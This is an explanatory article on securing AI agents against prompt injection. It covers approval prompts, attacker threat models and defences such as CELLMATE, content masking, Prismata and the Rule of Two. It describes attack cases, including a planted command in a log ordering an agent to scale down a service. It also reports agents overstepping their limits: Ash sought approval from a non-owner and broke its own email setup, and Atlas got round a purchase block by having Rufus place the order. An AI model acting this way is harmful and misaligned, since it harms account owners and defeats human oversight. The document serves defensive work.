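A permission prompt can't stop an action that the agent takes without asking. In EchoLeak, Copilot read the employee's data and displayed an answer, as the employee had asked it to do. In ZombieAgent, ChatGPT could read a connected inbox and open web pages without further approval. Asking for permission before every such step would make either product tiresome to use, and people would probably stop reading the requests.

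It also matters when the agent detects an attack. Manus detected an openly malicious email and stopped while trying to follow its instructions, but it warned its owner about the disguised code only after the code had run.

The confirmation prompt also has to reach the right person. In *Agents of Chaos*, a non-owner asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email and proposed resetting its whole email setup instead. It twice asked the non-owner, not the owner, for confirmation, and the non-owner approved both times. Ash then lost access to its mail, and the owner had to set it up again. The email with the secret was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

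AgentForger shows why the agent must not be able to change the approval setting on an attacker's instructions. Under the default setting, "Always ask", the employee would have had to approve any mail before the new agent sent it, but the attacker's prompt turned that setting off.

Blocking one agent may not be enough if another can complete the action. In a separate test of Atlas, Zenity's researchers got the agent to put a tablet in the basket of a signed-in Amazon account. OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing the purchase, but Atlas then asked Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, to place the order, and it did. Gulf News reports that Rufus complied without any planted text. Requiring the account's owner to confirm the payment would have covered both agents.

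Even a well-timed approval prompt may show too little. In the data injection attacks described earlier, one browser agent's approval prompt did not show which button it would click, and a coding agent repeated the attacker's false claim that a maintainer had recommended a package. A useful approval prompt for the support assistant would show the recipient's full address and the name of every attached file, taken directly from the tool call and not from the model's description of it. An employee who had only asked for help with a warranty question would then have a good chance of noticing an internal contract addressed to a stranger.

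The same request would help much less against a false refund, because the recipient would be a real customer, the task would be the one the employee had set, and only the amount would be wrong. To notice the error, the employee would have to check the order record, which is the work they had given to the assistant. Such requests are therefore most useful against planted commands that depart from the task, and less useful against false facts within it.

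Attackers can also try to keep their requests too small to prompt a check. The Zscaler site requested only 0.0012 ether, the cryptocurrency of the Ethereum network. A Zscaler director told SC Media that payments of $1 to $5 may be deliberately small, to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' typical spending limits.

Security researchers treat user approval as some protection. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports a flaw that let another browser extension start tasks in Claude for Chrome and read the user's email. Manifold Security, which found the flaw, rated it high by default and critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking". The attack required the victim to install the other extension, so someone who could only send the victim email could not have exploited the flaw.

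Users and vendors also have reasons to reduce approval prompts, since an agent that keeps stopping to ask saves less work. Willison notes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that in 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for Claude Code on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, Claude Code asks its user for approval less often, so the outcome of an attack depends more on the model's resistance and on automatic checks, and less on whether a person reads the request.

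## Which attacker a defence should be tested against

Suppose the support assistant's vendor has built a filter to catch planted commands. One tester emails the inbox as a stranger would. Another reads the filter's code, runs it privately and writes messages designed to get past it. The first may report that nothing got through and the second that almost everything did, and both reports could be accurate. Researchers argued about which kind of test matters well before agents existed, mostly over programs that classify images or detect malware.

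### The case for a strong attacker

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Under what became known as Kerckhoffs's principle, only the key should have to stay secret, because users can replace a leaked key more easily than a leaked design.

An outsider who buys a copy of an agent can often learn its data formats and the gist of its standing instructions, so a vendor shouldn't rely on keeping either secret. The random codes that ChatGPT Atlas gives to page elements are more like a key, because a copy of the product doesn't reveal the codes used in a victim's session. A tester following Kerckhoffs's principle would therefore get the product's source code but not the random codes from the victim's session.

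Weak tests have also made defences look better than they were. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference, all presented as robust against an attacker with full access. The defences protected image classifiers from adversarial examples, which are images changed so slightly that people see no difference but the classifier mislabels them. Attackers usually find such changes by computing the gradient, which measures how a small change in each pixel affects the classifier's error.

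Seven of the nine defences relied on making the gradient useless, for example by adding a step that has no meaningful gradient or by altering the image at random. Images that could fool the classifiers still existed, but the standard attacks could no longer find them. Athalye and colleagues replaced the added step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, or averaged over the random alterations. They defeated six defences completely and one partly, while keeping to the limits that each paper had set for its attacker. Under attack, classifiers with those six defences labelled 0% to 9% of images correctly, while a classifier trained on adversarial examples labelled 47% correctly.

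The seven papers assumed a strong attacker but tested their defences with attacks that were too weak, so the label "white-box" is little evidence by itself that a test was rigorous. Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs, including a black-box attack that succeeds more often than a white-box one. A white-box attacker can always ignore its extra information, so such a result suggests that the white-box attack was badly designed.

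### The case for a realistic attacker

Apruzzese and colleagues argued the other side in a well-known 2022 paper whose title begins "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". They worked with people in industry and, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), could not identify anyone who had computed gradients for a real attack.

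*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to software that looks for intrusions in network traffic. Real attackers can't see the gradients of an installed detector, and its owners don't let outsiders query it. It is more practical for attackers to make simple changes to their traffic, which requires no knowledge of the model. Defences against gradient attacks take substantial resources, and most bring little benefit. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) likewise points out that defenders who concentrate on adversarial examples may neglect easier methods of attack.

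A defence may need testing against gradient-based attacks even though known attacks don't use gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could make random changes and keep whichever works best. An attack that researchers find with gradients may therefore resemble one that a patient attacker would find by trial and error. Trial and error doesn't help an attacker who gets few tries or can't see the results, as is often true of someone emailing the support inbox.

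### What practitioners allow outsiders to do

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, checked how often the assumptions in research hold in practice. Between April and July 2023, 271 people who worked with AI models responded to an anonymous questionnaire, and 201 of them completed it. The researchers recruited them through personal contacts, LinkedIn and online communities. They asked 43 questions, including whether people outside the company could access the training data, the model, its inputs and its outputs.

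An outsider could have carried out a white-box adversarial-example attack on only 4.1% of the participants' models, and a black-box attack on 34.6%. The researchers also compared the number of queries that participants allowed with the number that 11 published black-box attacks needed.

| Queries allowed | Share of participants | Published attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
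| Fewer than 100 | About 16% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | About 16% | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is often too generous to the attacker, although each of the six types of attack they considered was possible against some participants' models. The mismatch is smaller than the table suggests, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works where outsiders may submit more, and about 24% of participants allowed at least 1,000.

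These figures don't carry over directly to agents. The researchers left out people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT. An outsider can also buy a copy of an agent and practise on it, however few queries the target company allows. However, 7.4% of the participants' models resembled the support inbox, in that outsiders could submit inputs but not see the outputs. An attacker in that position has to develop the attack on another model and hope it transfers. Grosse and colleagues want more research on this case.

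### Whether Liu's rule settles the dispute

Liu and colleagues judge an attack by how little it assumes and a defence by how much it withstands, so a study of a new attack should assume as weak an attacker as possible, and a study of a new defence as strong a one as possible. This is good advice for judging a single result, but it leaves several practical questions open.

Some attackers can't be ranked by strength. One may know the filter's code but send a single email, while another knows nothing about the filter and sends 5,000. A defence that stops the first may fail against the second. The rule also ignores how much a defence limits the assistant. An email assistant that refuses to open any email would withstand every attacker who relies on email, but it would be useless.

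A company may also have to choose between two imperfect defences. The table gives invented success rates for messages that the assistant has read.

| | Stranger who knows nothing about the filter | Expert who has studied the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 0.5% | 80% |
| Filter B | 1% | 5% |

Filter A is better against the strangers who write today, but Filter B would be better if an expert worked out and published an attack that strangers could copy. This is realistic, because some attacks from the public competition were easy to reuse. The company has to judge how soon such an attack might appear, and Liu's rule doesn't help with that.

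### Estimating risk and certifying a defence

Much of the disagreement disappears once estimating present risk and certifying a defence are treated as separate purposes.

To estimate present risk, a tester should imitate current attackers, who have limited knowledge and few tries, and should account for attack messages that the agent never reads. A white-box success rate could overstate this risk many times over. Critics of tests that assume unrealistic attackers are right when the results are used to estimate present risk. However, a realistic estimate goes out of date as attackers learn.

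Certifying a defence means supporting a claim that it will keep working. Athalye and colleagues found claims of this kind that were false. To test such a claim, the tester should have everything an outsider might eventually learn, and the time and skill to use it. But even the strongest tester should attack through a channel that outsiders have. Someone who can edit the assistant's prompt doesn't need to get past an email filter, so their attack wouldn't test the filter.

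Even a good test of a filter or a trained model covers only the attacks the testers thought of. Some designers avoid this limitation by assuming that the attack on the model succeeds.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

If planted text gives the attacker complete control of the agent, then c = 1 in the formula p = r × c × e, and the attacker's knowledge of the model no longer matters. The defence then has to lower e, the chance of harm. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives a reason to limit what an agent can do: a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it has authority to take.

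*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) applies this approach to agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers. The design has seven layers of control. A gateway checks every tool call, including its arguments, and the Kubernetes server checks each change again in case the agent has bypassed the gateway. Passwords never enter the agent's context, and the agent can connect to only a few network addresses.

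In one worked example, an attacker plants a line in a log that tells any agent reading it to reduce a shop's checkout service to zero running copies. If the agent complies, the gateway rejects the request because its rules forbid zero copies, and the server has the same rule. An attacker could ask for one copy instead, which might be enough to cripple a busy shop. Under the paper's sample rules, that request would pass both fixed checks, and only a person refusing to approve it would prevent the change.

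Podala Narasimha reports no measured attack success rates, delays or costs, but proposes experiments to obtain them. The paper also gives no figure for how many ordinary tasks the controls would block. A hijacked agent could still write misleading summaries or do harm through actions its rules permit.

*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested a design of this kind for agents that use a web browser. Restricting the agent's clicks was unreliable. When the researchers blocked an agent from going directly to a site, it got there through a search engine. They therefore control the requests the browser sends to websites, since a click has no effect on a user's account until the browser sends a request.

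The system works as follows:

1. A website publishes a list of what its requests mean, such as "place order", and the site or another trusted party writes permissions based on that list.
2. A model reads the user's task, but no outside content, and selects the permissions that the task needs.
3. The user confirms the selection.
4. The browser blocks any request that the permissions don't cover.

Meng and colleagues tested security on two tasks from the WASP benchmark, commenting on a software issue and upvoting one. They considered WASP's own planted texts too weak to test a defence, so they wrote 12 scripts that carried out the attacker's goals directly, as a fully hijacked agent would. The browser blocked all 12, including attempts to delete projects and steal access tokens.

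This result doesn't depend on how well an attacker can write planted text. But the permissions for these tasks excluded all 12 actions from the start, so the test shows that the browser enforces its rules, but not how many real attacks would break them. The test left out WASP's attacks on the Reddit-like forum, where the agent has permission to post and only the content of the post is harmful.

The system made page loading 7% to 15% slower. Meng and colleagues did not measure how many tasks an agent completes with it. In a separate test, models selected exactly the right permissions for 94% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of website. Some errors left out a permission the task needed, so the agent would have failed, and others granted more than it needed. The system also rejects vague requests, such as "purchase a coffee maker", which gets no permissions because it names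 no website.

### Hiding untrusted content

Untrusted Content Masking, a defence by Nikolić and colleagues, replaces comments, reviews and other untrusted parts of a web page with labelled blanks, so the agent never reads any commands written there. If the agent needs information from a blank, it asks a second model, which reads the hidden text but can answer only in a restricted form, such as yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list. A command to visit another site doesn't fit any of these forms. The researchers assume that the attacker fully controls the second model's answers, so the defence doesn't rely on that model to resist attacks.

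None of the strengthened WASP attacks succeeded against this defence. On 100 tasks across ten imitation websites, three recent models completed about as many tasks as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. On a working copy of GitLab, they completed slightly fewer, because some tasks required free text, such as a description of the feature a user had requested. When the second model could return text that the user had approved, the agents completed as many tasks as before.

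The strict guarantee requires every untrusted part of the page to be labelled correctly. Nikolić and colleagues would prefer website owners to add the labels, but they also had a model infer them from the page's structure. The model missed none of the groups of untrusted elements on Reddit, about 7% on Booking and about 11% on GitLab. The agent would see anything the model missed.

An attacker can also supply false facts in a permitted form. If the agent asks whether an issue is critical, the attacker can make the answer "yes". The support assistant would be difficult to protect this way because customers' questions are free text. The second model could report that an email concerns a kettle and a warranty, but an employee would have to approve the wording of anything more unusual.

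Villa, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Prismata*, tried to protect web agents without help from website owners. For each button or link, a model receives only the user's task, the element and the chain of page elements that contain it. It then decides whether the task requires that element. A planted review elsewhere on the page isn't in the chain, so it can't influence the decision.

Another check reads the page from the outermost elements inwards and decides each element's label before looking inside it. When it reaches a heading such as "Reviews", it treats everything under that heading as untrusted. The system then either removes that content or lets the agent read it but not click on anything in it.

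The researchers checked 5,664 real pages to see how often this could fail and found 90,408 pieces of untrusted content. Only 1.2% of these contained something an agent could click or fill in. In 94 cases, or 0.1% of the total, nothing earlier in the chain indicated that the content was untrusted.

In tests on imitation websites, an agent interacted with three types of malicious pop-up 85.5% of the time on average. Prismata reduced this rate to 0.7%. When there was no attack, Prismata lowered the share of tasks completed from 29.9% to 26.6%, or by about a ninth. Under attack, the agent completed 23.0% of tasks with Prismata and 4.5% without it. Prismata raised the cost of running 20 tasks from $1.11 to $1.62.

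The agent used GPT-5.4 mini, which failed most of the tasks even without Prismata, so the loss could differ for a more capable model. Prismata also isn't designed to stop attacks that stay within the user's task, such as a fake review meant to influence a purchase.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have no more than two of the following properties in one session, unless a person or another reliable check supervises it:

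- it can process untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta. The rule's last property is broader than the corresponding condition in the trifecta because it also covers harmful changes that send no data out.

The support assistant has all three properties. Adapting Meta's example of an email agent gives the company three ways to comply.

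| What the company restricts | How the assistant would work | What the company would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads mail only from trusted senders | Help for new customers |
| Private data | It answers from published warranty terms | Answers that depend on orders or internal documents |
| Unsupervised action | It drafts replies, and an employee sends them | The time employees spend checking drafts |

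Meta doesn't report how well the rule protects agents or how many tasks they complete under it. It acknowledges that a user may approve an action blindly, and that the rule doesn't cover less serious effects of prompt injection, such as a false statement in the agent's answer. Persistent memory is another problem, because the rule applies to a single session. The company would have to treat memories that came from a stranger's text as untrustworthy input too, even in a session where the assistant opens no new mail.

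Limits on which tools the assistant may use don't prevent a false refund either, but a gateway like Podala Narasimha's could stop it if one of its rules compared the amount with the order record. The rule would work even if the attacker knew about it, as long as the attacker couldn't change the record.

### From a white-box audit to an outside attack

To set such limits, a developer has to know how outside text can reach a dangerous tool. Reading the source code is a good way to find out. *AgentXploit* automates this audit with two agents. One searches the code for paths from data that an attacker might control to a sensitive operation, such as running a command. The other attacks a running copy of the system, using only the interface that the attacker would have. A path remains only a hypothesis until a separate program confirms that the attack produced the harmful result.

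The researchers tested the system on 72 known vulnerabilities in 12 open-source agent projects. On average, the first agent found 71.8% of the known paths, and the full system found and successfully attacked 59.3%. Codex alone reached 38.4%, or 46.3% with a matching token budget. Therefore, about one in six of the paths the first agent correctly identified did not lead to a confirmed attack.

Developers shouldn't treat every reported path as a real weakness, because two of the five reports were false alarms in the one project where the researchers checked them all by hand. A failed attack also doesn't show that a path is safe, because all 72 vulnerabilities in the test were exploitable, including those the attacks failed to exploit.

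An outsider may still be unable to use a confirmed attack path. In 59 of the 72 cases, the attack starts at an interface such as the user's chat with the agent, which may not be open to the public. The other 13 start in outside data that the agent reads later, such as a retrieved document. The full system succeeded in 59.0% of these 13 cases and Codex in 28.2%, though the difference is uncertain with so few cases. For the support assistant, a path that starts in an employee's chat matters when the attacker is an insider, but anyone can use a path that starts in the body of an email.

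### A threat model for the support assistant

The company could write its threat model as follows, but it should replace the example number of messages with one based on its own mail system.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Any member of the public with an email account. Employees, the vendor, publishers of installed tools and people with stolen passwords need separate threat models. |
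| Goals | Obtain an internal document or another customer's data, change the amount of a refund, or plant a false memory. |
| Knowledge | Everything a buyer can learn about the product, the company's website and the usual customer questions. The attacker doesn't know the company's settings, its private files or the employee's exact request. |
| Abilities | Send up to 200 emails over three months, and practise without limit on a purchased copy. |
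| Observations | Replies from the company, and any requests that reach the attacker's own server. |
| Test of present risk | Testers with this knowledge send messages through the real mail filter. They record how many the assistant reads, how many change its behaviour and how many do harm. |
| Test of the defences | Testers also receive the source code and the company's settings, and place messages directly in the context. In a further test, they assume that the assistant obeys every message. |
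| Required result | Even then, the assistant can't send internal information, exceed the refund in the order record or save text from an email to memory unless an employee approves the exact action. |
| Remaining risk | The assistant may give a customer a misleading answer, an employee may approve a harmful action, and a flood of messages may overload the inbox. |
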